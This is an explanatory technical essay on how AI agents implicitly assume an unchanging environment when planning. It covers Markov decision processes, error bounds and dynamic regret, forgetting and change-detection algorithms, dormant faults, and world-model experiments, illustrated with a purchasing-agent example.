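# Hidden stationarity assumptions in how AI agents plan over long horizons

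## What it means for an agent to assume a fixed world

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions one after another in pursuit of a goal. It may steer a robot, run a warehouse or, if it is built on a language model, work through a task by writing text and calling software tools. It learns from past data, but the environment it acts in may have changed since. An environment is *stationary* if its rules (what each action leads to and what earns reward) do not change with time. An agent makes a *stationarity assumption* when it plans as if its environment were stationary. Engineers sometimes build in this assumption deliberately because it makes learning much easier, but it often enters through the data or the notation without anyone noticing until the rules change.

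An agent might plan a year of purchasing for a small manufacturer. It has four years of records of supplier prices and delivery times, and every Monday it decides what to order, from whom, and how much to hold in stock. It bases its plan for next November on what suppliers did in earlier Novembers.

### Stationarity in a Markov decision process

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, here the stock levels, open orders and current quotes. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as ordering 500 bearings from supplier A. *Transition probabilities*, written p(s′ | s, a), give the chance of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A *reward*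 is a number that scores each step, here the money earned minus the money spent. The agent follows a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

The agent's *planning horizon* is how far ahead it looks when choosing actions. A designer can fix an end point, say 52 Mondays, or multiply a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives a useful rule of thumb of γ = 1 − 1/T for an agent that expects to run for about T steps. For 52 weekly steps, γ is about 0.98, and a reward a year away counts for about 36 percent of the same reward today. The purchasing agent therefore gives substantial weight to November's prices.

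The stationarity assumption is that, for every state and action, the probabilities of each next state and reward are the same at every time t, so p(s′ | s, a) has no time index. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, write the next state as F(state, action, random noise) and the expected reward as r(state, action), where neither F nor r depends on time. They note that most leading algorithms in the field rely on this assumption. Authors do not always discuss it at length. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2019) includes it in a numbered list of assumptions, while *A Graphical Approach to State Variable Selection in Off-policy Learning* (2025) includes it only for completeness.

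Under this definition, a lot can change in a stationary environment. Stock can run down over the year, and the agent can change its own habits. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of obstacles that move one cell at every step. Their positions keep changing while the rule that moves them stays fixed. If they start to jump two cells, the rule has changed. A rise in freight costs every December is also part of a fixed rule if the state includes the month.

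Any changing MDP can be made stationary by putting the full date into the state. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this helps little when an agent lives through events only once. The agent cannot go back to last March to try another supplier, or collect a sample from next March. The practical value of stationarity is that it lets an agent use old experience as evidence about the future. Under standard conditions, it also guarantees that a single unchanging policy can be optimal. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that without stationarity, the best action in the same state may differ at different times.

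### Where the assumption enters

To plan, an agent must predict the results of its actions. A *world model* is a learned predictor of those results. The purchasing agent's world model might be just a table of average delivery times. A language model can also serve as one, because it learns a good deal about the effects of actions by learning to predict text. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes some agents that consult a separate world model and others in which one model both predicts and acts.

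The trouble can start with the data, when an agent pools records from before and after a change. Suppose that supplier A delivered in two weeks for three years and has taken six weeks for the past year. An average that weights the four years equally is three weeks, which matches no actual order. Li and colleagues faced this problem in a study of medical interns who received phone prompts to move more. People get used to such prompts or tire of them, and a prompt that helped at first may later do harm. The researchers tested for change and then learned only from the latest stretch of data that looked stationary. In some medical specialties, this added about 100 steps a day per person on average.

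Language models pool data from different periods on a far larger scale. Developers typically train them on a fixed snapshot of the web. *TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) instead proposed training separate models on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024 and, for each question, switching off every model whose slice ends after the question's date. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, found that whether a single model learns to use dates in the text depends on the order of the training data. They trained small language models on invented biographies of 25,000 people whose employers and other details changed between 2000 and 2024. When the dated records were in random order, conflicting values for the same person appeared close together, so the model had to use the year to tell them apart, and it answered well for all periods. When each person's records were in chronological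 order, neighbouring records mostly agreed. Knowing the year then barely reduced prediction error, and the model did well mainly on the period it had just seen.

Fresh data do not remove the problem, because a plan also depends on future conditions. Lecarpentier and Rachelson define a *snapshot* as the stationary MDP obtained by fixing a changing environment's rules as they are at one moment. A planner that uses today's snapshot will value next November's stock at today's prices, even if its data on today's prices are exact. If the transition probabilities can move by at most L per step, they can be up to kL away from the snapshot k steps ahead. In a 52-week plan with weekly steps, the possible error in the last week is 52 times that in the first. Theorists measure the effect of such errors with *dynamic regret*, the reward a planner loses compared with one that always uses the best policy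 for the current rules.

A language model also has no clock, so a price quote in its input is the same string of characters whether it is an hour or three weeks old. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) write in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* that agents "by default, assume a stationary context". An agent may therefore act on an old observation that it should have rechecked, or look up again something that hardly ever changes, such as the radius of the Earth.

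A language model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. Because updating them is expensive, most language-model agents run with *frozen weights*, which stay fixed during use, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026). Such an agent can adapt only through its *context*, the text or interaction history available to the model when it chooses. The context is also its only source of information about events after the *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) gives December 2023 as the cutoff for Meta's Llama 3.1. A purchasing agent running on that model in December 2026 would rely on freight-market information that is three years old, unless someone supplied newer information. *EvoBelief* (2026) adds that a frozen model's general expectations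 can also be wrong about a particular environment from the start, and that the environment may keep changing during use.

An agent's memory can reintroduce the assumption of a fixed world. Some learning agents store their past steps and train on them repeatedly, most often on those where their value estimates were furthest off. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that once the agent's estimates have caught up with a change in the environment's rules, the steps with the largest errors are often those from before the change, so the agent keeps training on outdated experience.

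Deleting memories at a certain age is too crude a fix, because an agent may still need old information. A two-year-old note that supplier A closes for most of January, for example, may be useful in December. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, propose that an item in the context is valid if the agent decides better with it than without it under the current rules. A *stale* item was right when the agent acquired it but no longer is.

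### Three senses of "assume"

The sentence "this agent assumes a stationary world" can mean three things. It can mean that the planner was built with a single transition table that can't vary with time, which can be checked by reading the code. It can mean that the agent has learned a belief, so that something in its weights or memory represents the rules and treats them as unchanged. Checking this requires questioning the model or taking measurements inside it. Or it can mean that the agent acts in ways that fit no other belief, which someone can test by changing the rules and watching what the agent does.

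An agent can be stationary in its construction but not in its behaviour, or the reverse. A purchasing agent that re-estimates delivery times every Monday from its last ten orders treats those times as fixed within each plan, yet its orders will adjust to a slowdown after a few weeks. Zhao and Zhu's chronologically trained models are the opposite case. The text stated the year and the design allowed the models to use it, but training did little to encourage this.

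A language model may not have a single belief about a given question. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that stating a year in the prompt readily changes the year a model gives when asked, but almost never changes the year implied by its choice of verb tense. This is only indirect evidence here, since it concerns the date and not the rules of an environment. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a model's answer to "might prices have changed?" as a report of what drives the orders it places.

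It is also hard to tell from an agent's behaviour whether it assumes a fixed world. Suppose the agent reorders from supplier A on last year's terms. It may believe that nothing has changed, it may judge that checking would cost more than it saves, or it may be repeating the most common pattern in its training data without representing prices at all. An experiment can narrow this down by offering a free price check before a large order, which an agent with any doubt about the price should accept. But this inference assumes that the agent is trying to save money and noticed the offer.

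An agent that assumes the rules are unchanged may plan differently from one that does not know the current rules, even if both give the same answer to a direct question. For example, two agents might know that supplier A used to deliver in two weeks. One is certain that it still does, while the other thinks there is a 70 percent chance that it does and a 30 percent chance that delivery now takes six weeks. Asked for the most likely delivery time, both answer two weeks. In this example, a late delivery stops production at a cost of $10,000, ordering four weeks too early costs $1,000 in storage, and calling the supplier costs $50. The uncertain agent expects to lose $3,000 if it orders two weeks ahead and $700 if it orders six weeks ahead, so it calls the supplier first. The certain agent expects to lose nothing by ordering two weeks ahead, so it sees no reason to spend $50 on a call.

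Assuming a fixed world is more troublesome than not knowing whether the world has changed, because an agent that is certain nothing has changed has no reason to check. An agent can drop the assumption without knowing how the world will change. For example, the planner that Lecarpentier and Rachelson study knows the current rules and a limit on how fast they can change, and it plans for the worst case within that limit.

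### Kinds of change

Experiments differ widely in what they change, and success under one kind of change is weak evidence of success under another. Wibowo and colleagues distinguish five parts of the interaction that can change. The last row of the table below comes from a longer list by Run and Ding.

| What changes | In the purchasing example |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The year opens with half the usual stock |
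| Observations | The supplier's website begins to show prices without tax |
| Execution of the policy | A compressed version of the same model picks different orders |
| Transition probabilities | Deliveries take six weeks where they took two |
| Rewards | The owner now cares about emissions as well as cost |
| Meaning of an action or tool | The "quantity" field now counts boxes, where it used to count pieces |

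Under the definition used here, only the last three make the environment non-stationary (a field with a new meaning counts because the same action now has a different result). The others can mislead an agent just as badly. Timing also matters. Wibowo and colleagues distinguish a gap between training and deployment from a change during use. For an agent with frozen weights, a change during use is often easier to catch, because the agent's context may contain results from before and after it. If the change happened between the training cutoff and the first day of work, the agent has no such results to compare.

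Changes also differ in how they unfold. The rules may change abruptly at a *changepoint*, as when a supplier goes bankrupt. They may *drift*, as when wages push prices up a little every month. Or old conditions may recur. After a changepoint, the agent should drop the old data quickly. Under drift, it should give recent data more weight. If conditions recur, it should keep old records and recognize when they apply again. An agent that always relies on the last few weeks of data will do well in a test with one changepoint but badly when old conditions return every January.

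Finally, changes differ in how visible they are to the agent. A supplier may announce a new price list, in which case the agent only has to read and believe it. More often the evidence is a run of late deliveries that could also be bad luck, or it arrives months after the order. Wibowo and colleagues construct a case where the agent's first observations carry no evidence of the change. A robot begins 70 percent of its runs on the left, and its camera works properly. After the change, it begins only 30 percent of its runs there, and the camera swaps left and right. The camera therefore shows "left" at the start of 70 percent of runs both before and after the change. The robot can detect the change only by moving and seeing itself go the wrong way.

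Engineers who build forecasting systems face a closely related problem called *concept drift*, in which the relation between a model's inputs and what it predicts changes, gradually or suddenly, and the forecasts get worse. A common defence is to monitor the errors and retrain the model when they rise. A system that forecasts other people's sales eventually receives the true figures whatever it predicted, but an agent's choices determine which outcomes it observes. Once the purchasing agent has dropped supplier B for being slow, it sends B no more orders, so its delivery records will never show that B has become the fastest supplier.

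## What theory says a changing world costs a planner

Lecarpentier and Rachelson assume a limit on how fast the world changes, which implies that a planner's predictions get worse the further ahead it looks. That limit applies to one prediction at a time. But an agent chooses between plans by the total reward it expects from each, and errors in that total grow faster because one wrong prediction about where the agent will be affects the value of everything it does afterwards.

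### How the error grows with the horizon

Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and the agent knows the reward function. It plans H steps ahead with a model that was exactly right A steps ago. Since then the transition probabilities have moved by at most d per step, and they keep moving while the agent carries out its plan. We measure this movement by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the chance that a supplier delivers within two weeks falls from 70 to 68 percent and the chance of delivery in the third week rises by the same amount, the distance is 0.02.

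Number the steps of the plan from 0 to H − 1. At step k the model is A + k steps out of date, so its prediction of the next state can be off by at most d(A + k). At worst, this moves that much probability from the best possible next state to the worst. After step k there are H − 1 − k steps left, which can earn anything from 0 to H − 1 − k in total. The error at step k can therefore change the predicted total by at most d(A + k)(H − 1 − k). Summing over all the steps gives the bound:

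d × [A·H(H − 1)/2 + H(H − 1)(H − 2)/6]

The part containing A comes from the model's age when the plan starts. The rest comes from change during the plan, which even a fresh model would not capture. Doubling a long horizon multiplies the age part by about four and the other part by about eight. The table shows the result for d = 0.0001 and A = 100.

| Horizon H | Error from the model's age | Error from change during the plan | Total | Share of the maximum reward |
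|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 4.6% |
| 30 | 4.35 | 0.41 | 4.76 | 15.9% |
| 100 | 49.5 | 16.2 | 65.7 | 65.7% |

With these numbers, the model's probability for any next event is never off by more than two percentage points. The predicted total is off by at most 0.46 out of 10 for a 10-step plan, but it can be off by 65.7 out of 100 for a 100-step plan. Updating the model just before planning would remove 49.5 of that error and leave 16.2. In general, change during the plan causes more error than starting with an outdated model only when the plan is more than about three times as long as the model's age.

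This bound is for the worst case, in which the probabilities always move in the same direction and in the way that does most harm. Changes that cancel out, or that affect states the plan never reaches, do less harm. Still, simple cases come fairly close to the bound. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks down for good. It never broke down while the agent was learning its model, but since then the chance of a breakdown has risen by 0.0001 with every step. The model predicts a total of 100 over 100 steps, while the true expected total is about 56.

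If expected rewards also drift, by at most r per step, the bound grows by r × [A·H + H(H − 1)/2]. Reward drift is a milder problem because a wrong reward affects only one step, unlike a wrong transition, which affects all the later ones.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) prove in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that, for discounted rewards, the agent's chosen plan can fall short of the best plan by up to twice the error in the predicted totals. The loss can be this large because the planner can underrate the best plan and overrate a worse one. Suppose the best 10-step plan is worth 8.0 but the model predicts 7.55, while another plan is worth 7.1 but the model predicts 7.56. Neither prediction is off by more than 0.46, but the planner picks the worse plan and loses 0.9. For the 100-step plan, the error is 65.7, and twice that is more than the maximum possible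 loss of 100, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

### Dynamic regret and the variation budget

The bound above applies to a single plan made with a given model. An agent that keeps learning can correct its model, and theorists ask how much reward it must lose even if it learns as well as possible. They usually study *episodes*, runs of H steps after which the agent starts again. They add up the dynamic regret over all the episodes, comparing the agent in each one with the best policy for that episode's rules.

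Dynamic regret is a demanding standard. Suppose one supplier is cheapest in the first year and another in the second. An agent that stays with the first supplier for both years may do as well as any agent that makes one fixed choice, and so have no regret in the ordinary sense. But its dynamic regret is the amount it overpaid in the second year.

How much regret is unavoidable depends on how much the world changes, which theorists measure with a *variation budget*. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines the budget by taking, for each step of the episode, the largest change in any expected reward and the largest change in any set of transition probabilities from one episode to the next, then adding these up over the whole run. It measures changes in transitions with a distance twice as large as total variation. The budget, written D here, limits the total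 amount of change but not its timing, so one sudden jump can use up as much of it as a thousand small movements.

Mao and colleagues prove a lower bound that no algorithm can beat. For every algorithm there is a changing environment in which its dynamic regret is at least of order

S^(1/3) A^(1/3) D^(1/3) H^(2/3) T^(2/3)

where S is the number of states, A is now the number of actions, and T is the total number of steps. "Of order" means that the formula leaves out a constant factor.

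The proof builds an environment out of blocks. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) uses the same idea in a simpler setting, where the agent repeatedly chooses among options and no choice affects what comes later. The estimates here leave out constants and the number of options. An adversary cuts the T steps into blocks of b steps. Within a block nothing changes, and one option is better than the others by about 1/√b, which is about the smallest difference that b noisy observations can reveal. The agent therefore spends much of the block choosing wrongly and loses about √b. At the start of the next block, the adversary picks a new best option so that nothing the agent has learned helps it. The agent loses about T/√b over all T/b blocks.

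Shorter blocks increase the agent's loss but use up the adversary's budget faster. Each change uses about 1/√b of the budget, and there are T/b changes. Setting the total used equal to D gives a block length of about (T/D)^(2/3) and a loss of about D^(1/3) T^(2/3). With a million steps and a budget of 1, the blocks last about 10,000 steps and the agent loses about 10,000, or 1 percent of the maximum reward. With a budget of 1,000, the blocks last about 100 steps and the loss is about 10 percent.

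Mao and colleagues build their blocks from hard planning problems and change only the transition probabilities, so their bound holds even if the reward function never changes.

Dividing the bound by T gives a bound on the average loss per step, which is proportional to (D/T)^(1/3). A good learner's average loss shrinks towards zero if the environment is stationary, or if it changes a little and then settles down. But if the environment keeps changing at a steady rate, D grows in proportion to T, and the worst-case average loss stays above some fixed level however long the agent runs. Reducing the rate of change a thousandfold reduces the bound on average loss only tenfold.

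### Forgetting, scheduled restarts and detection

An agent in a changing world has to rely on recent data, and the algorithms differ in how they decide what is recent enough.

Some algorithms discard old data continuously, using a *sliding window* that keeps only the last w observations. Cheung and colleagues show that the regret is then at most of order wD + T/√w. The term wD comes from stale data and grows with the window. The term T/√w comes from noise, which is greater when a short window leaves the agent with few observations. The bound is smallest when the window has about (T/D)^(2/3) observations, which is also the length of the adversary's blocks.

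The designer needs to know the variation budget to set that window, but in practice nobody does. Cheung and colleagues therefore add a second learning algorithm that tries different window lengths in successive stretches of the run and gradually favours those that have yielded the most reward. This raises the upper bound on regret from order D^(1/3) T^(2/3) to order D^(1/4) T^(3/4). For a million steps and a budget of 1, the new bound is about three times as large if the constants are equal.

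Other algorithms restart on a schedule. RestartQ-UCB, proposed by Mao and colleagues, learns as if the world were stationary but erases everything it has learned at fixed intervals. Frequent restarts let it adapt quickly, but it spends more of its time relearning. With the best schedule, its regret is within a factor of H^(1/3) of the lower bound, ignoring logarithmic factors. In a simulated task with abrupt changes, it earned 1.36 times as much reward as the same algorithm without restarts, and 2.52 times as much as an algorithm that also restarted but explored by occasionally acting at random. The schedule again depends on the budget, and a version that works without knowing the budget has a weaker guarantee.

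A third approach is to watch for a change and restart only when one occurs. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) adds this to any learning algorithm designed for a stationary world. In most episodes, the learner acts and learns as usual. At regular intervals, DARLING inserts a *probing episode*, in which it takes actions at random and uses the results only to look for changes, not to train the learner. For every combination of state, action and step, it records the rewards and the next states, and a statistical test checks whether their averages have shifted. If any test raises an alarm, DARLING erases the records and resets the learner.

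The probing episodes are necessary because a good learner gradually stops taking actions that look inferior, and so stops collecting data about them. Probing lowers reward because random actions are usually poor. Probing less often reduces this loss but delays the detection of changes, so the analysis uses the rate that balances the two.

Gerogiannis and colleagues study environments that change abruptly N times and stay fixed in between. They prove that any algorithm has regret of at least order √(S·A·H³·N·T) in some such environment, where T now counts episodes. Their algorithm, DARLING, matches this bound up to logarithmic factors without being given the number of changes. The proof that it does so assumes that the changes are far enough apart to detect and that random actions reach every state with some minimum probability.

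| Approach | What it does with old data | Regret if it knows how much the world changes | Regret if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window (Cheung and colleagues) | Drops each observation at a fixed age | D^(1/3) T^(2/3) | D^(1/4) T^(3/4) |
| Scheduled restarts (Mao and colleagues) | Erases everything at fixed intervals | D^(1/3) T^(2/3) | D^(1/3) T^(2/3) + T^(3/4) |
| Detection and restart (Gerogiannis and colleagues) | Erases everything after an alarm | Not needed | √(N·T) |

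The table leaves out problem size and logarithmic factors. The last row is not directly comparable with the others because it covers only abrupt changes. When there are few such changes, the agent can use all the data from each long stable stretch, so √T can replace T^(2/3).

Before DARLING, MASTER was the leading algorithm that needed no advance knowledge. Gerogiannis and colleagues report an error in MASTER's proof that they believe nobody can repair. They also calculate that, in their simplest test problems, its alarm could not go off until at least 10^19 episodes in. In their experiments, which ran for 50,000 episodes in each of ten environments, DARLING earned more reward than every competitor. In the hardest setting, the rules changed 659 times on average, or about once every 76 episodes. DARLING also did well under gradual drift, which its guarantee does not cover. Almost all the experiments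 broke the conditions of DARLING's proof, which suggests that those conditions are stricter than the method needs in practice.

All these guarantees are for agents that can collect a lot of experience. The purchasing agent makes 52 decisions a year, so it would need almost a thousand years to make 50,000, and suppliers' terms would change long before then. The algorithms also don't help when old conditions return, because the agent has erased its data and has to learn winter conditions from scratch each year.

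*POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) studies a case where an agent should keep its old data. The agent faces a series of tasks whose transition probabilities all lie within a distance σ of a common centre. For each new task, it mixes the average of its earlier models with fresh data, giving the average more weight when the tasks are more similar. With ten new observations of each action and many earlier tasks, that weight is about 91 percent if σ is 0.1 and about 29 percent if σ is 0.5. This works when conditions vary around a stable average. If prices only rise, there is no such average, and the mixture lags behind.

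### Why a worse model calls for a shorter plan

An agent that cannot improve its model can still change how far ahead it plans. Jiang and colleagues distinguish the discount factor used to judge the agent from the one the agent uses to plan. With a lower planning discount factor, the agent looks less far ahead. If the model is perfect, using a different discount factor for planning can only make the result worse, though a shorter horizon saves computation.

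With a model learned from limited data, a shorter horizon can give a better plan. Let γ* be the discount factor by which the agent is judged, γ the one it plans with, and n the number of times it has observed the result of each action in each state. If no reward exceeds 1, Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

(γ* − γ) / ((1 − γ*)(1 − γ)) + (2 / (1 − γ)²) × √(log(2·S·A·P/δ) / (2n))

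The first term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, which falls to zero as γ approaches γ*. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which shrinks with more data but grows with the planning horizon. The best horizon is therefore an intermediate one, and it gets longer as n increases.

P is the number of policies that are optimal under some set of transition probabilities. If the agent maximizes only the immediate reward, and no two actions tie, there is just one such policy, whatever the model predicts. As the agent looks further ahead, its best policy depends more on the model, and P can grow to nearly the total number of possible policies. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting in statistics, where a very flexible curve follows the noise in a small data set. A far-sighted planner has many policies to choose from, so it is more likely to find one that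 looks good only because of an error in the model.

They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions, and judged every plan with a discount factor of 0.99. The agent had between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour to learn from. The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed well below 0.99. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment and found the same pattern. It also showed that the bound is far too pessimistic for choosing a horizon. With fewer than 50,000 samples, the bound is lowest when the agent does not look ahead at all, but in the experiments an intermediate horizon was best with far less data.

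These results concern models that are wrong because data are scarce. A stale model is wrong because the environment has changed since the data were collected. The n in the formula counts observations of the environment in which the agent will act. If a purchasing agent counts a million delivery records from before a port closed, the formula would favour a long horizon, even though the records describe conditions that no longer exist. Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing the horizon by cross-validation, which means learning a model from part of the data and testing the plan on the rest. This does not solve the problem, because the test data are as old as the training data.

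The underlying argument does carry over to stale models. Arumugam and colleagues prove a more general theorem about any two environments that differ only in their transition probabilities. If the agent considers only a restricted set of plans, its loss is at most the value it gives up through that restriction plus twice the largest error in the value of any plan in the set. The bound holds whether the error comes from too little data or from data that are too old. So an agent that suspects its model is stale has a reason to prefer plans whose value depends little on the model, such as short plans. But it must estimate how stale the model is from something other than the old data.

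Using the same horizon for every state may also be too crude. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes setting the horizon separately for each state, according to how much model error accumulates around it. If it is mainly freight terms that keep changing, the purchasing agent might then plan its freight only a few weeks ahead and its steel orders a year ahead.

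### Changes that the current policy cannot reveal

Monitoring prediction errors catches only changes that affect what the agent observes. After the purchasing agent has dropped supplier B, the error in its predictions about its own orders can stay at zero while its dynamic regret keeps growing, because it loses money every week by not using B.

Some mistakes last much longer than others. An agent that overrates a supplier places orders with it and soon finds out. If it underrates a supplier, it orders elsewhere and may never learn that it was wrong. An agent therefore tends to notice when something it uses gets worse, but not when something it avoids gets better.

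*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) formalizes this problem by calling a change *dormant* under a policy if everything the agent observes while following that policy has the same probability distribution as before. The observations then carry no information about the change, so neither more data of the same kind nor a better statistical test can detect it. For example, a robot might have a weakened motor in a joint that its present task never uses. The weakness matters when the robot gets a new task that needs the joint, and by then there may be little time to recover.

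The only remedy is to take an action that the current policy would not take. In their setup, the agent has a limited number of test movements, each of which exercises one motor. It compares the robot's response with what it would expect from a healthy motor and from a faulty one, then updates its estimate of where the fault lies. It picks the next test by how much the test is expected to reduce risk relative to the resources it uses. After locating a fault, the agent estimates how much strength the motor has left and adjusts its policies for future tasks. If it cannot show that a policy will work well enough, it uses a safe fallback.

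The share of faults this method found varied widely across six simulated robots. In a two-legged running robot modelled on a cheetah, it found 75 percent, against 8.5 percent for randomly chosen tests. In a swimmer, almost every method found almost every fault. In a humanoid, this method found only 16.5 percent, while the best competing method found 24 percent. In a separate experiment, it found about 20 percent of faults when limited to two tests before the new task arrived, and about 48 percent when allowed four. An agent that tests for hidden changes can therefore still miss most of them.

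DARLING's random episodes serve the same purpose and need no list of possible faults, but they are much less efficient. Outside a simulator, random actions can also be expensive or dangerous. A purchasing agent could place a small trial order with B every few months, but it could not order random quantities from random suppliers one week in every twenty.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

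Testing an agent by changing its world and watching its performance has the same weakness. If the change does not affect what the agent was going to do, the tester learns nothing about what the agent assumes. An alternative is to infer from the agent's choices the transition probabilities it assumes, and compare them with those under the old and new rules.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is possible for an agent that is good at enough different tasks. The agent receives a goal, which can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state, then taking a certain action, then reaching another state. The number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also be to complete either of two sequences. The theorem assumes that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.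 It makes no assumption about the agent's internal workings or training.

The method is to offer the agent a series of either-or goals and watch which alternative it goes for. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, sets out the steps clearly. In the purchasing example, someone might want to know what chance the agent gives a supplier of delivering within two weeks. The agent must place 100 orders with the supplier, and there are two ways to succeed:

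- The agent starts by pressing a red button, and at most k of the 100 orders arrive on time.
- The agent starts by pressing a blue button, and more than k of them arrive on time.

The agent has to commit with its first action, so the button it presses shows which outcome it treats as more likely. The questioner repeats this for different values of k. A competent agent presses blue when k is low and red when k is high. If the true chance is 70 percent, the switch comes at about k = 70, and dividing that value by 100 gives the estimate. Doing this for every state, action and next state recovers the full table of transition probabilities.

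If the true probability is p, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each order uses two sub-goals and the button uses one, so 100 orders make a goal of depth 201. If the true probability is 70 percent and the agent falls at most 10 percent short of the best possible success rate, the estimate is within about 5 percentage points of the truth. The error shrinks as the goals get deeper, so an agent that succeeds at very deep goals must have learned accurate probabilities, even if it fails fairly often. Rare events are an exception, because the error can be large relative to a very small probability.

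The result requires an agent that plans more than one step ahead. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step need not reveal anything useful about the probabilities, even if it performs perfectly, because it has to know which action is best but not by how much. Cifuentes extends the main result to agents that partly randomize their choices, provided that δ is below one half, and to agents that cannot observe the full state of their environment.

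Both papers assume a stationary environment. Richens and colleagues list this among the assumptions of their theorem, and Cifuentes defines the transition probabilities as independent of time. The argument needs this assumption because it treats the 100 orders as trials with the same chance of success. Since the theorem assumes a fixed world, it can show that a capable agent has learned that world's rules, but not that the agent assumes the rules are fixed.

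The procedure could still help to show which world an agent has learned. Suppose an agent became competent under old rules and its weights have been frozen since. The procedure needs only the agent's choices, so someone can run it after the rules change. If those choices still meet the competence condition for the old environment, the theorem applies to that environment, and the recovered probabilities must be close to the old ones. If they are close to the new ones, the agent has somehow taken account of the change. If the procedure recovers a 70 percent chance of on-time delivery when the supplier now delivers on time only 30 percent of the time, that would be good evidence that the agent is planning for the old world. It would be better evidence than a bad month's results, which could have many causes.

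In the theorem, an agent's choice may depend on its whole history, so the questioner could ask the same questions at the start and again after the agent has seen 20 late deliveries. If the answers stay the same, the agent is treating the old probability as fixed. If they change, it has updated its estimate, though it may still treat the new value as permanent.

We could find out whether it does only by including dates in the questions. Suppose an agent expects the supplier's reliability to fall steadily from 70 to 30 percent over the next 100 orders. If it has to place them on a fixed schedule, it will switch buttons near k = 50, just like an agent that expects a constant 50 percent. Asking separately about the first 20 orders and the last 20 would distinguish the two agents. The schedule is essential because the goals in the theorem have no deadlines. Without a schedule, an agent that expects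 deliveries to get worse could press the red button and wait for the supplier to become unreliable before placing any orders.

Such a test requires the agent to understand unusual goals and pursue them seriously and consistently over hundreds of variations. Richens and colleagues report that, in experiments, their procedure recovered accurate models even from agents that fell well short of the theorem's standard of competence. But those experiments, like the theorem, concerned a world with fixed rules.

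## Experiments with learned world models when the dynamics change

Agents that plan with a learned world model are convenient for testing the stationarity assumption. An experimenter can change a simulator's rules at a chosen moment, then compare the model's predictions with what happens and measure how much reward the agent loses. Most of this work uses simulated robots, so the rules, which researchers call the *dynamics*, determine how a body or an object moves in response to a command.

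### Why stored experience keeps teaching the old rules

DreamerV3 is a well-known agent of this kind. One network, the encoder, compresses each observation into a list of numbers called a *latent state*. Another predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. The agent then trains its policy on imagined sequences, in which the policy repeatedly picks an action and the model predicts the result. If the environment changes and the model is not updated, the policy keeps learning from predictions based on the old dynamics.

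The world model learns from a *replay buffer*, a store of the agent's past steps. After the dynamics change, the buffer contains both old and new steps, and the new ones take a long time to outnumber the old. If the buffer holds 150,000 old steps and the agent samples it evenly, 10,000 new steps make up only about 6 percent of the training data. After 90,000 new steps, most of the data still describe the old dynamics.

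In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) measured the effect of changed dynamics on a simulated two-legged walker. Yang trained a DreamerV3 agent until it walked well, then either doubled gravity or halved the motors' strength. Yang then compared three ways of adapting, using copies of the agent. The first copy kept learning from the full buffer. The second reset and relearned the part of its model that predicts movement. The third kept its model but cut the buffer to the latest 10,000 steps, so that new experience soon replaced the old. The table shows the average reward per episode, which was about 900 before the change.

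| Change | Frames since the change | Keeps all data | Resets the model | Discards old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 0 to 30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | 30,000 to 90,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motors at half strength | 0 to 30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motors at half strength | 30,000 to 90,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

The agent that kept all its data never recovered. Discarding the old data led to faster recovery than resetting the model, though the two ended up about equal. The best agent earned only about half of its former reward. A walker with weak motors may be unable to do better, but the experiment included no agent trained only under the new dynamics to test this. All the runs also started from the same trained agent.

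Discarding old data hurt performance when the change was small, because much of the old experience was still useful. With gravity at 1.5 times its normal strength, the agent that kept its data recovered to about 900, while the agent that discarded its data levelled off at about 716.

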